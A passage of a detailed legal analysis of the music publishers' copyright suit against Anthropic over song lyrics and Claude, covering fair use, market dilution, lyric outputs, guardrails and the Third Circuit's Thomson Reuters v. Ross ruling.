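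The publishers' best answer is that their lyrics contributed nothing to Claude's other abilities. They said the record contained no evidence that training on lyrics had helped Claude write computer code, solve equations or interpret radiology images.

The publishers also argued that the book rulings gave too little weight to money. *Warhol* requires judges to balance the difference in purpose against the commercial nature of the use. According to the publishers, Alsup didn't consider commerciality at all in assessing the training, and Chhabria acknowledged it but gave it no weight. The publishers preferred a 2025 Delaware ruling, then on appeal, against a company that had used Thomson Reuters' case summaries to train a competing legal research tool. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed by the digital civil liberties group, replied that *Warhol* had not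 changed the law as much as the publishers claimed, because the Supreme Court had reaffirmed *Campbell* and *Google* in that decision.

The publishers' motion also argued more broadly that copyright exists to give human beings a reason to create. Claude needs no such incentive, they said, and a federal appeals court has held that a machine can't be an author. CCIA replied that the people who operate Claude respond to incentives and can own the copyright in what they make with it. EFF pointed out that the Copyright Office has registered more than 6,000 works made with AI. That answers the point about authorship, but not the publishers' worry that songwriters will earn less and stop writing, which is a claim about the market.

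### Whether Anthropic needed the lyrics

In August the publishers argued that if Anthropic has no particular need for their lyrics, as the company claims, it has no justification for copying them, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). The publishers had already argued in their March motion that Anthropic could buy a license or stop training on the lyrics.

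The argument depends mostly on the publishers having already won on the question of purpose. Under *Warhol*, a copier needs some other justification when the copy serves the same purpose as the original. When the purposes differ, that difference provides much of the justification, and it matters less whether the copier could have done without a given work.

Nearly every novelist and newspaper could also make this argument about their own work. At roughly 300 words a song, the lyrics to 499 songs come to about 150,000 words. In a collection of 200 billion words, that is less than one word in a million, and Claude would be practically the same model without them. If that were enough to defeat fair use, a developer would lose the right to copy each work, one by one, even though it needs the collection as a whole.

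Still, the older cases help Anthropic less than its supporters suggest. CCIA compared training to Google's scanning of tens of millions of books for a search tool, which the Second Circuit held to be fair use in 2015. Google had to scan each book to make its text searchable, whereas Anthropic could train Claude without any particular song. Apart from *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, there is little precedent for copying works in bulk when the copier doesn't need any particular one.

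It would be more useful to ask whether Claude needed to train on any lyrics. A developcould test this by training two small models, identical except that one never saw lyrics. If that model wrote bad songs but did everything else equally well, the publishers would have good evidence that the lyrics served the purpose they allege. If it wrote equally good songs, the copying would seem unnecessary, but the publishers' dilution claim would be weaker, because Claude could have flooded the market without copying any lyrics.

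So the publishers' argument depends on lyrics mattering for writing songs and for very little else. That may well be true, but it is an empirical claim that neither side can establish by arguing about *Warhol*.

### Lost fees for displaying lyrics

The publishers claimed three kinds of market harm. One was to the business of licensing lyrics for people to read. The publishers license lyrics to services such as Genius, Spotify, Apple Music and YouTube, and to the aggregators LyricFind and Musixmatch, which sublicense them to Google and others. The publishers argued that when Claude prints lyrics, Anthropic offers what these services offer without paying for it, and that the licensing business would collapse if every AI company did the same. They made a similar claim about licenses for samples, remixes, sheet music, karaoke and greeting cards, because Claude had also combined their lyrics with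 other text.

Anthropic answered with expert analysis that Claude had not reduced interest in online lyrics and that its current guardrails were "extremely effective", according to PayAuthors. The first finding is fairly direct evidence, because demand for lyrics websites should fall if Claude is replacing them. Anthropic's other point, that anyone can read lyrics free online, is weaker on this factor. Licensed sites pay the publishers even when readers pay nothing, so there is a market to harm.

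The harm comes almost entirely from Claude's outputs, so it affects the training claim only if Lee treats those outputs as a consequence of the training copies. Chhabria's remarks about regurgitated books give the publishers some support for that view. But Anthropic could win this point just by persuading Lee to analyze training and outputs separately.

### AI songs and the royalty pool

The publishers' main example of dilution is music streaming. Services such as Spotify pay rightsholders out of a royalty pool, in proportion to how often listeners play their songs. Suppose the pool is $100 and there are 1,000 plays, 100 of them of the publishers' songs. The publishers earn $10. If listeners then play AI songs another 250 times and the pool stays the same, the publishers have 100 of 1,250 plays and earn $8, even if none of the AI songs copies a line of theirs.

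The size of the loss depends on what else changes:

| What happens | Publishers' plays | All plays | Pool | Publishers earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI songs | 100 | 1,000 | $100 | $10.00 |
| People play AI songs on top of their usual listening | 100 | 1,250 | $100 | $8.00 |
| AI songs replace a quarter of everyone's usual listening | 75 | 1,000 | $100 | $7.50 |
| AI songs attract new subscribers, who enlarge the pool | 100 | 1,250 | $125 | $10.00 |

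The last case may be unlikely, but the publishers' argument assumes that it doesn't happen.

To blame Anthropic for part of the $2, the publishers would first have to show how many of the 250 plays went to songs with lyrics by Claude. If 50 did, then without them the publishers would have had 100 of 1,200 plays and earned $8.33, so Claude cost them 33 cents. They would then have to show what difference the copying made. If Claude could have written the lyrics behind 40 of those 50 plays just as well without training on the publishers' songs, the copying accounts for only the other 10 plays and cost the publishers about 6 cents.

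These numbers are invented, and the real shares could be much larger. But a court can't conclude from a flood of AI songs that Anthropic's copying caused harm without some estimate of both shares.

The publishers have a legal answer to the first problem. Courts must consider what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread, and the publishers relied on this rule in their August brief, according to PayAuthors' summary. Lee could therefore count songs by every text model whose developer trained on unlicensed lyrics, which makes Claude's own share less important. The rule doesn't solve the second problem, because a song isn't an effect of copying lyrics if the model would have written an equally good one without the copied lyrics.

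### The evidence for dilution

Complete Music Update's *Claude's AI lyrics cause market dilution say music publishers* quotes the publishers telling Lee that the harm was "not hypothetical". They said songs made with "tools like Claude" were saturating streaming services and even reaching the Billboard charts. That phrase is vague for a case about one company's model.

Most of the public figures come from the music industry's friend-of-the-court brief, RIAA's *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), which the record labels' trade association filed with seven other music organizations:

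- The streaming service Deezer was receiving more than 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in September 2025, about 28 percent of everything it received. By November it was receiving more than 50,000, or 34 percent.
- In a survey for Deezer, 97 percent of people couldn't tell AI-generated music from music made by humans.
- Spotify announced in September 2025 that it had removed millions of spam tracks, and acknowledged that such tracks can dilute the royalty pool.
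- CISAC, an international federation of societies that collect royalties for creators, commissioned a study that estimated a 24 percent loss of revenue for creators within a few years.

The Deezer figures count uploads, and a song that nobody plays takes nothing from the royalty pool. They also count complete recordings, whereas Claude writes text. RIAA said that the tracks could not exist without the recordings that AI music companies had copied, and nobody accuses Anthropic of copying recordings. RIAA also explained that some music generators use a text model to write the words, but it didn't identify one that uses Claude. The CISAC figure is a forecast from an organization with an interest in the answer. Together, this evidence makes it plausible that AI songs are taking some royalties from human songwriters, but it is weak evidence about Anthropic.

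The publishers gave one example that fits Claude better. An advertiser who needs words for a jingle could ask Claude instead of hiring a songwriter. Claude's text would then directly replace text the advertiser would have paid for, with no need for a music generator. But the songwriter loses a future commission, while the fourth factor concerns the market for the works that Anthropic copied. The example would count for more if the advertiser would otherwise have licensed one of the 499 songs.

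They also cited interviews with creative professionals that Anthropic had conducted using Claude. Some interviewees feared that AI would saturate streaming services and bury human work. The interviews show that some Claude users take dilution seriously, but they don't measure any loss.

Anthropic's most effective evidence came from Universal, the parent company of several plaintiffs. In March 2026, the month the publishers filed their motion, Universal told investors that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue" for its revenue, according to Anthropic's brief, as quoted by Complete Music Update. In September, Anthropic added that Universal had publicly denied that generative AI was causing competitive harm to music publishing.

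These statements are hard to reconcile with the claim that the harm has already happened, though they don't rule it out. A real loss may be too small for a company of Universal's size to call material. The statements also describe current revenue, while a fair use analysis considers potential markets and what would happen if everyone did what Anthropic did. To win summary judgment on dilution, the publishers need Lee to find that no reasonable jury could doubt the harm, and Universal's statements give a jury a good reason to doubt it.

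### Whether lawful competition counts

Anthropic responds that copyright law does not recognize dilution as a harm. "The fair use inquiry is anchored on the problem of substitution, not competition," it wrote in April. In its view, someone who writes a new song with Claude's help is a competitor, and no lyric Claude wrote replaces any particular lyric in the training data.

EFF raised several objections to the royalty-pool example. It argued that Lee has to assess Anthropic's copying, while it is other people who decide to write songs with Claude and upload them. It also argued that Congress should decide how to respond to a new technology. It noted that painters once feared photography would end portraiture, but many later made money selling photographic reproductions of their paintings.

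CCIA offered a better objection, which also applies to the royalty pool. Its example was a children's book about a trip to the zoo. If an AI model helps people write popular books about zoos, the book's author loses sales whether or not the developer trained the model on her book. In the streaming example, the other rightsholders' income falls from $90 to $72. This 20 percent loss matches the publishers' and falls equally on songwriters whose work no developer copied. CCIA concluded that a theory of harm can't be right if it fails to distinguish writers whose work was copied from those whose work wasn't.

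The publishers' partial answer is that an author whose work nobody copied has no claim because there was no infringement, but the harm to other authors is still real. RIAA made a similar argument, and added that the wording of the fourth factor doesn't limit which market effects count. But CCIA's example shows that much of the loss may come from the existence of capable AI models and have little to do with whose songs went into them. A judge who accepts dilution in principle would still have to separate that loss from any loss caused by training on particular songs.

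Edward Lee and Rebecca Tushnet, filing as Copyright Law Professors (2026), added the argument that denying fair use because of new, lawful songs would violate the First Amendment. They said it would penalize one group of speakers, people who use AI to create. One of their examples was Chief Justice John Roberts's son, who made a song with AI.

The professors' argument seems less persuasive than CCIA's. If Judge Lee ruled against Anthropic, the company would have to pay for copying lyrics, but people who write songs with Claude could still publish those songs. The professors' argument would be stronger against an order that took Claude away from those users.

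### Lost fees for training

The third kind of harm is lost fees from AI developers who would otherwise pay to train on lyrics. The publishers said they had already licensed works for training to Udio, which runs an AI music generator, and Klay Vision, which is developing an AI music platform. They cited *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit treated the licensing of a handful of real-estate photographs as evidence that a market was more than hypothetical.

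RIAA listed more deals, including those Universal and Warner had signed with Stability AI and one the music publisher Kobalt had signed with ElevenLabs. Musixmatch had signed AI licensing deals for lyrics with the publishing arms of Sony, Universal and Warner. Every AI music deal on the list dates from August 2025 or later, so Lee now has evidence of a market that she did not have in March 2025, when she declined to define one for the publishers.

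Anthropic replied that the publishers can't claim this market at all, according to PayAuthors. This is the same circularity objection that came up in the injunction dispute and in *Kadrey*. EFF quoted the Supreme Court's warning about circularity in *Google v. Oracle* and said the problem remains even though some licenses exist.

RIAA argued that lost license fees count as market harm. It relied mainly on *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which scientists at an oil company had photocopied journal articles. The Second Circuit counted the lost fees because the journals' publishers had already set up a way to pay for photocopies. Under this approach, courts avoid circularity by counting only markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". RIAA said that the cases AI companies cite involved markets that nobody had shown to exist. In one of them, *Tresóna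 Multimedia v. Burbank High School* (2020), the Ninth Circuit refused to count lost fees for snippets of songs that a school choir had used in new arrangements.

The new deals help the publishers, but the argument based on them is still partly circular. A developer that signs a license while the law is unsettled is partly paying to avoid a lawsuit, as EFF suggested. The price therefore reflects the chance that a court will reject fair use, which is what Lee has to decide. *Texaco* also helps the publishers less than it seems to, because the scientists copied the articles to have them available to read, and the court had already found that this purpose wasn't transformative. If Lee finds that training is transformative, she will have a reason to follow Alsup and Chhabria and disregard the lost licensing fees.

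Another weakness of the deals with Udio and Klay is that both companies make products for generating music, so they mainly need songs. Their deals are therefore little evidence of what a general-purpose developer would pay for lyrics among billions of other texts. OpenAI's agreements with the Associated Press, Time and The Atlantic, which RIAA also cited, are a closer comparison because they concern text for a general-purpose model.

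### What outsiders said was at stake

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I* lists two friend-of-the-court briefs for the publishers and four for Anthropic. The technology group Chamber of Progress and Engine Advocacy, which represents startups, jointly filed one of the four. The blog discloses that its author took part in the law professors' brief.

For the music organizations, the case is about whether AI companies will pay for music as other businesses already do. RIAA said that labels and publishers have long licensed huge catalogs to streaming services and could do the same for AI developers. It argued that Anthropic could easily afford licenses, citing investors' $380 billion valuation of the company in February 2026.

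Book, newspaper and journal publishers had no direct interest in lyrics, but they also sell text to AI companies. The Association of American Publishers and three other organizations warned in their *Brief of Amici Curiae AAP, N/MA, STM, and Authors Guild* (2026) that a ruling for Anthropic "could also eviscerate a vital market" for licensing their members' work. Their members include more than 2,200 news and magazine publishers, over 17,000 writers, and academic publishers that publish more than 60 percent of journal articles in English. The organizations also told Lee that Alsup and Chhabria had been wrong to disregard lost training fees. They presumably hope she will be the first judge in her district to count those fees, because that would help their members in their own negotiations and lawsuits.

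The technology companies' groups warned of the opposite danger. CCIA said that copyright owners could block uses that have nothing to do with entertainment. It cited engineers' use of Claude to plan a route for NASA's Mars rover, and an OpenAI-powered app that describes surroundings to blind people. It also recalled that film studios had once tried to stop home video recorders, which later became one of their largest sources of income. The AI examples show how useful the models are, but the publishers answer that none of those uses depends on song lyrics.

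The law professors emphasized AI research as a whole. They said the field had failed for decades until researchers discovered that models improve when developers greatly increase training data, computing power and model size together. By their argument, the purpose of copying so much text is to build a better model, and a rule that lets owners withhold their works would interfere with the method that finally worked.

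EFF was more concerned about who could build models. Many developers start from Common Crawl, the web archive that also supplied Anthropic. EFF cited a study finding that at least 64 percent of the large language models published between 2019 and 2023 used Common Crawl data. The archive holds more than 9.5 petabytes of material from all kinds of websites. EFF said that identifying and paying every owner would be virtually impossible, so a licensing requirement would favor the few companies rich enough to make deals.

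RIAA also replied that a developer can leave out works that are hard to license, and that this difficulty doesn't make every other work free. That is reasonable to ask of Anthropic, which has billions of dollars and could probably replace or filter much of its data. It would be much harder for a university laboratory or a new company, so a victory for the publishers might leave the largest AI developers with fewer competitors.

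## March to September 2026: the arguments about lyrics that Claude produces

Even if training Claude on lyrics was fair use, Anthropic could still be liable for the lyrics Claude writes out. The publishers say those outputs infringed their copyrights in all 499 songs, and Anthropic says the person who types a prompt makes any resulting copy.

### Four kinds of output

The disputed outputs differ in what they copy and in what the user asked for:

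| Output | What infringement requires | Could fair use apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrics that a user requests by song title | Proof of copying, which a verbatim text supplies | Very rarely |
| Lyrics that appear in answer to some other request | The same proof, and more than a trivial amount of the song | Sometimes, for a short quotation with comment |
| Mixtures and altered versions | Substantial similarity to the protected words of a particular song | For parody or comment; otherwise probably not |
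| New lyrics that copy no particular song | Nothing can meet the test | No need for it |

For any of these, the publishers must prove that the output copies enough protected expression to be substantially similar to the song. That is easy when a user names a song and Claude prints the words. A match that long can't be a coincidence, and Anthropic admits training at least one Claude model on a dataset with the lyrics to at least 100 of the songs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion asking judge to rule* (2026).

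The publishers cited *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985) to argue that such copies are not fair use. In that case, *The Nation* printed about 300 words from Gerald Ford's memoir of more than 200,000, and the Supreme Court held that this was not fair use. The precedent is a little weaker than the word counts alone would make it, because the memoir was still unpublished and the magazine had spoiled a paid deal with *Time*. But the publishers hardly need *Harper*, because a full lyric takes the entire work and serves the same purpose as a licensed lyrics site.

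Indirect requests are more varied. Music Business Worldwide reports that the publishers found examples in Anthropic's records of users who wanted translations, guitar chords, homework help, articles designed to rank well in search engines, or new songs. If a student asks for help with an essay about a song, fair use probably covers quoting two lines to discuss them, but the essay is a weak justification for printing the whole song first. A full translation is an adaptation, which normally needs a license.

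The student's purpose may not count. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), a commercial copy shop made course packs for students, and the Sixth Circuit judged the shop by its own commercial purpose. Lee could judge Anthropic the same way if Anthropic makes the copy, but the student's homework purpose would matter if the user makes it.

The publishers called the mixtures "mashups and mangled copies" and compared them to unlicensed remixes. Their best authority is *Dr. Seuss v. ComicMix* (2020), a case about a book that put *Star Trek* characters into the settings of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* The Ninth Circuit rejected the fair use defense, partly because the book did not comment on the original. But *Campbell* protects a rewritten lyric that makes fun of the song it copies, and some altered lyrics may keep too little of the original to infringe at all. Lee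 would have to read these outputs one by one, so they are poorly suited to a single ruling. At the October hearing she suggested that some might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*.

New lyrics that borrow only a style or theme do not infringe copyright, however many Claude writes. They matter only to the training claim, as evidence of market dilution.

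### What the publishers' tests found

According to Concord Music Group, the publishers' investigators asked Claude for the lyrics to the 499 songs by name and obtained verbatim or near-verbatim copies of all of them. Claude also produced the publishers' lyrics in response to dozens of indirect requests and requests for adaptations. Robert Leonard, a linguistics professor whom the publishers hired as an expert, compared the outputs with the originals and confirmed that the overlap was substantially verbatim. His analysis adds little, since anyone can compare the lyrics.

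The publishers also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in a 2024 interview that models shouldn't reproduce copyrighted content verbatim and testified in his deposition that it was "against the law" for them to output it. These statements make it awkward for Anthropic to defend such outputs as fair use. But the legal question is for Lee to decide, and Amodei's testimony leaves open whether the company or the user breaks the law.

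Other evidence concerns what Anthropic knew and wanted. According to an internal memo from August 2023, models like Claude "memorize A LOT, like a LOT", and co-founder Benjamin Mann testified that some content is "worth memorizing". The publishers also cited a public Anthropic fine-tuning dataset in which people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The publishers said the dataset included requests for their lyrics, and that the reviewers had chosen accurate lyrics over inaccurate ones.

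To show that ordinary users wanted lyrics too, the publishers had earlier counted more than 170,000 records of prompts and outputs containing the word "lyric" in nine days of 2023 (Complete Music Update, 2025). That number is an upper limit because it includes records from people who wanted help writing their own songs, and it doesn't measure how often Claude copied one of the 499 songs.

The tests have a similar gap, because obtaining every song at least once doesn't show how many attempts it took. Atkins (2025) reported in *Anthropic Seeks Music Publishers' Claude IP Testing Data* that Anthropic pressed for the investigators' prompts and outputs at a December 2025 hearing. The publishers objected that this was Anthropic's third attempt to get around work-product protection, which shields material that lawyers prepare for litigation. Van Keulen made the publishers disclose how many prompts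 had failed.

How often Claude supplies lyrics matters a great deal for market harm but not much for infringement, because a single copy can infringe. People might stop visiting lyrics websites if Claude supplied the lyrics on every second request, but nobody would use it to look up lyrics if it did so once in 500 requests.

Some of the evidence is also old. BMG, another music company, sued Anthropic over lyrics in March 2026. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that all six of BMG's examples come from a 2023 declaration by the investigator in the publishers' case, and that BMG itself describes later models as having stronger guardrails. The publishers have newer examples, and say that after they sued, Claude still reproduced lyrics from songs including "American Girl", "Dog Days Are Over" and "White Christmas".

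### Prompts by the publishers' own agents

Anthropic's main objection to the tests is that the publishers' agents typed many of the prompts. Copying a song with the owner's permission isn't infringement. So if the person who types the prompt makes the copy, and that person works for the publishers, Anthropic can argue that no infringement took place. In March 2025, Lee had left open whether an investigator's prompt could count as infringement by a user.

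The publishers cited two decisions by federal trial judges in Los Angeles. *Universal City Studios v. TickBox TV* (2018) concerned a device that helped people stream pirated films. The judge accepted an investigator's repeated access to the films as evidence that customers had access too. *Elohim v. Total Music Connection* (2015) concerned karaoke businesses, where the plaintiffs' own agents had played the songs. The publishers cited it to show that a business is liable for what it performs or displays to an investigator.

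*TickBox* helps the publishers less than *Elohim* does. It was a secondary-liability case, in which the investigator's experience represented that of infringing customers, and the publishers no longer have a secondary-liability claim. A karaoke business is a better comparison for Claude, because the business itself supplies the words when a customer picks a song. The Eighth Circuit's decision in *Olan Mills v. Linn Photo* (1994) also favors the publishers. A photo shop had copied portraits that a studio's investigator brought in, and the court held that the studio did not give the shop permission by sending an investigator to catch it.

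In *Olan Mills*, though, the shop plainly made the copies. If Anthropic makes the copy when Claude answers, it probably doesn't matter much who entered the prompt. But if the user makes it, an investigator's prompt proves nothing against Anthropic, and the publishers would need to show that real users infringed and that Anthropic is responsible for that infringement. They might have used secondary liability to hold Anthropic responsible, but they gave it up in April.

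### *Cox v. Sony* and the abandoned claims

They did so less than four weeks after the Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* on March 25, 2026. Record companies had won $1 billion from Cox, an internet provider, in 2019 because it had kept serving customers who pirated music. The Supreme Court ruled 9–0 for Cox. A company is now liable for contributory infringement only if it intends people to use its service to infringe, not merely if it knows that some customers do. Roughly, this means the company must encourage infringement or tailor the service to it.

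Lee had let the contributory claim against Anthropic proceed in October 2025 largely because the guardrails suggested that the company knew about specific infringements. After *Cox*, the publishers would have had to prove that Anthropic wanted users to infringe, and the guardrails are evidence that it did not.

Concord Music Group's notice of dismissal does not give a reason or mention *Cox*. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *On same day Anthropic's summary judgment motion is due* (2026) suggested that the decision "might be" the reason but noted that it was already several weeks old. Complete Music Update's *Fallout from Cox mega-damages reversal continues as publishers streamline Anthropic claims* (2026) called *Cox* the likely reason. Other plaintiffs have since done the same. The New York Times abandoned its contributory claim against OpenAI after OpenAI invoked the new intent standard,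 according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). The same site's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims in lawsuits* (2026) predicts that most of the remaining contributory claims will disappear.

On April 19, while the two sides were conferring about the motion that Anthropic would file the next day, the publishers told Anthropic that they planned to drop the two claims. Dropping them at that point was a way to avoid losing on them. Anthropic asked Lee for judgment on both claims anyway.

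So *Cox* was probably the main reason the publishers dropped the contributory claim, but it can't fully explain their decision, because they also dropped the vicarious claim, and the Supreme Court did not review vicarious liability in *Cox*. An appeals court had already rejected that part of the record companies' case in 2024 because Cox's customers paid the same fee whether or not they pirated anything. Lee had accepted a different theory against Anthropic, that it earns money from each request for lyrics.

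The publishers may have had two other reasons. First, both claims required proof that users infringed, and much of the publishers' evidence came from investigators. Second, it is hard to argue that users are the infringers while also arguing, as the publishers mainly did, that Anthropic makes the copies. The publishers also gave up little money, because the Copyright Act allows one award of statutory damages per work, however many ways a defendant infringed it. Winning on training or on direct infringement by outputs would entitle them to the same range of damages.

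### Who makes the copy

The volitional conduct requirement is more about whether a defendant caused the copying than whether it meant to. The requirement goes back to a 1995 decision in Lee's district, *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom*, about an internet provider whose computers automatically copied whatever users posted. The judge held that the provider had not directly infringed, because it had only run a system that other people used to make copies.

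A lyric reaches a Claude user roughly like this:

1. Anthropic gathers text that includes the lyric and trains Claude on it.
2. Anthropic fine-tunes the model, partly on people's judgments about which answers are better.
3. A user types a prompt.
4. Claude generates the lyric word by word on computers that Anthropic owns or rents.
5. Anthropic's filters either block the answer or let it through to the user.

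Anthropic emphasizes that Claude writes nothing until a user prompts it, while the publishers point to everything Anthropic does before and after the prompt.

The Ninth Circuit gave its test in *VHT v. Zillow*, the case about real estate photographs. A company infringes directly if it exercises control beyond the general operation of its website, selects material to copy or transmit, or instigates the copying. Zillow was directly liable for photographs its staff had picked and tagged for a searchable collection, but not for those its system stored automatically after other people submitted them.

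The publishers argued that Anthropic meets this test because it selected the training data. That shows that Anthropic made the training copies, which nobody disputes, but the publishers must also show that it caused the separate copy that appears when Claude outputs a lyric. They cited *Atari v. Redbubble* (2021), in which a judge in Lee's district wrote that a company's automated acts "remain volitional" if it designed its software to perform them for its own profit. If Lee reads that sentence broadly, the requirement will have no practical effect, because almost every automated service will infringe directly.

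*Fox v. Dish* (2014) is a better precedent for Anthropic. Dish offered a recorder that could save a whole evening's programs from the four big networks. Dish chose the channels and the hours, but the Ninth Circuit agreed that the customer who switched on the feature, not Dish, probably made the copies.

The publishers can answer with a distinction Justice Antonin Scalia drew in his dissent in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014). Customers of a copy shop decide what to copy, he wrote, while a video-on-demand service chooses the content it offers. A user who types a song title into Claude supplies none of the lyrics, so Claude looks more like video on demand. But nobody at Anthropic compiled a catalog of songs for users. The company wrote in September that it had collected lyrics "only as a byproduct" of assembling a large and varied set of texts, according to MLex's *Anthropic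 files reply for judgment against music publishers' US copyright claims* (2026).

The fine-tuning dataset could matter most here. If people working for Anthropic rewarded Claude for getting the publishers' lyrics right, the company did more than collect them with the rest of the web, and its position resembles that of Zillow's staff with the tagged photographs. The publishers would still have to connect those ratings to the Claude models that printed the lyrics.

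Anthropic's argument is much weaker when the user never asked for an existing lyric. The person who wanted a new song about Buddy Holly's death did not choose to copy "American Pie" and may not have recognized it. Concord Music Group argues in its motion that Anthropic's rule would penalize users for "infringements they never requested and could not control". But the publishers tested requests by title for all 499 songs and ran only dozens of tests with other kinds of prompts. If Lee accepts Anthropic's argument only for direct requests, the output claim could shrink to a small share of the songs.

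Even for direct requests, the publishers seem to have a slightly better argument, because Anthropic's model supplies every copyrighted word. But *Dish* makes that far from certain, and none of these precedents involved a machine that writes text.

### Whether guardrails prove control

In August the publishers added that Anthropic's guardrails show that it controls what Claude writes and therefore acts with volition, according to PayAuthors.

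The argument has some force. Unlike the owner of a self-service photocopier, who doesn't see what customers copy, Anthropic can inspect a request or an answer and stop it, so it does more than leave a machine running. *VHT* also expressly mentions control.

But being able to stop a copy is different from making it. Control over someone else's infringement is part of the test for vicarious liability, the claim that the publishers abandoned. If a filter were enough to prove direct infringement, the publishers could revive most of that claim without proving that any user infringed. A video site that scans uploads for copyrighted music would directly infringe every song its scanner missed, while a site that never scanned anything would be safer. A failed guardrail is also evidence that Anthropic was trying to prevent that particular copy.

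The publishers say that Anthropic added guardrails only after the lawsuit, but according to PayAuthors, Anthropic says it had long used them and later strengthened them. The federal rules of evidence normally stop a plaintiff from using a later safety measure to prove earlier fault, so that defendants aren't afraid to fix things. The rules do allow such evidence to prove control when the defendant disputes having it. The publishers may therefore be able to use the later guardrails to prove control, but filters that Anthropic installed in 2024 would show only that it could have blocked a lyric in 2023.

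Anthropic did not admit infringement by agreeing to keep the guardrails, although the publishers claimed in 2025 that it had "conceded the merits" of the output claim. Music Business Worldwide printed their statement in *UMG's AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit*. The guardrails help the publishers mainly by supporting better evidence about how Anthropic trained Claude to answer requests for lyrics.

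### The claim about removed copyright information

The publishers' remaining claim, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, requires them to show that Anthropic intentionally removed copyright information and knew, or had reason to know, that this would help someone infringe or hide infringement. Anthropic told Lee that after almost two years of evidence-gathering the publishers "have not identified a single work in suit" from which it had removed this information, according to MLex's *Anthropic argues using music lyrics to train AI is fair use* (2026). In September Anthropic cited *Doe v. GitHub*, a new Ninth Circuit decision that, as PayAuthors describes it, treats a language model's outputs as new works from which nobody has removed anything. That reasoning doesn't obviously cover the publishers' allegation that Anthropic stripped the notices from web pages before training.

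## September 2026: the first appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use

The music publishers urged Lee to follow a Delaware ruling, *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, instead of *Bartz* and *Kadrey* while that ruling was still on appeal. The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld it on September 29, 2026, three weeks after Anthropic's last brief and three weeks before the hearing in San Jose. The decision is the first by a US appeals court on whether AI training is fair use, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). But Ross had built a legal search engine that didn't generate text, so it isn't obvious how much the decision matters for Claude.

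### What Ross copied and what it built

Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, offers court opinions, which anyone may copy, and material that its own editors write, including headnotes. Each headnote summarizes a point of law from an opinion, in 800 characters or fewer where possible, and links to the passage it summarizes.

Ross, a startup founded by three computer science students from the University of Toronto, wanted to answer lawyers' plain-language questions with passages from about ten million opinions. It asked for a license to train its software on Westlaw content, but Thomson Reuters refused, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). Ross then hired a company called LegalEase Solutions to write training examples, roughly as follows:

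1. A writer framed a legal question, often by rewording a Westlaw headnote. To invent an example, "A landlord who accepts late rent waives the right to evict" might become "Does a landlord who accepts late rent waive the right to evict?"
2. The writer added four to six passages from court opinions and labeled each one great, good, topical or irrelevant. The great passages were most often the ones that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.
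3. Ross converted about 25,000 of these memos into a machine-readable form, and its software learned from them which passages answer which questions.

The finished search engine showed users passages from opinions, not headnotes. In its request for an appeal, ROSS Intelligence (2025) said it used 0.076 percent of Westlaw's more than 28 million headnotes, or about 21,000. The ruling covers only 2,243 of them. Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions but differed significantly from the opinions. The trial judge compared the texts and concluded that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 of these.

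That judge, Bibas, normally sits on the Third Circuit and heard the case as a visiting judge in Delaware. In 2023 he left most of the dispute to a jury. He reversed himself in February 2025, writing that "a wise man knows when he is wrong", and ruled for Thomson Reuters on fair use (Bibas, 2025). He then let Ross appeal before the case was over. *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes him conceding that the questions of originality and fair use were both "hard under existing precedent".

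### An ordinary copyright case

Writing for all three appeals judges in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", although Ross had presented it as a case about the future of legal AI. In her view, the court only had to apply established rules to a company that "aspired to be a direct competitor" and had used Westlaw's material for "a highly similar purpose".

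The evidence that Ross competed with Westlaw was unusually clear. Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw and charged similar prices. Its executives hoped customers would use it instead of Westlaw, and some law firms did switch.

Ross first argued that nobody can own a short paraphrase of what a judge has held. The court disagreed, because copyright requires only a minimal "creative spark". According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the judges found that spark in the editors' choices about which legal issue to cover, which facts and reasoning to include, and how to describe the point accurately and concisely. They did not decide whether a headnote that copied a judge's words verbatim would qualify, because none of the 2,243 headnotes did that. Song lyrics easily meet this standard, so the originality ruling adds nothing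 to the publishers' case.

### The four factors

On the first factor, Ross mainly argued that it used the headnotes only to train its software, whereas Westlaw shows them to lawyers. The court accepted that training was an "intermediate step" and that it "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use". But it also considered the purpose of the training, which was to build a product that helps lawyers find relevant law, as Westlaw's headnotes do. The court concluded that the use was "minimally transformative, at best", as quoted by the consultant Brinsa (2026) in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*.

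Ross had made this conclusion easier to reach. At the June argument, it conceded that "at some level" the two products were the same to a user, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Thomson Reuters had also trained its own AI search function, WestSearch Plus, on the headnotes. So Ross's purpose would have matched one of Thomson Reuters's own uses even if the court had described that purpose narrowly, as training legal search software.

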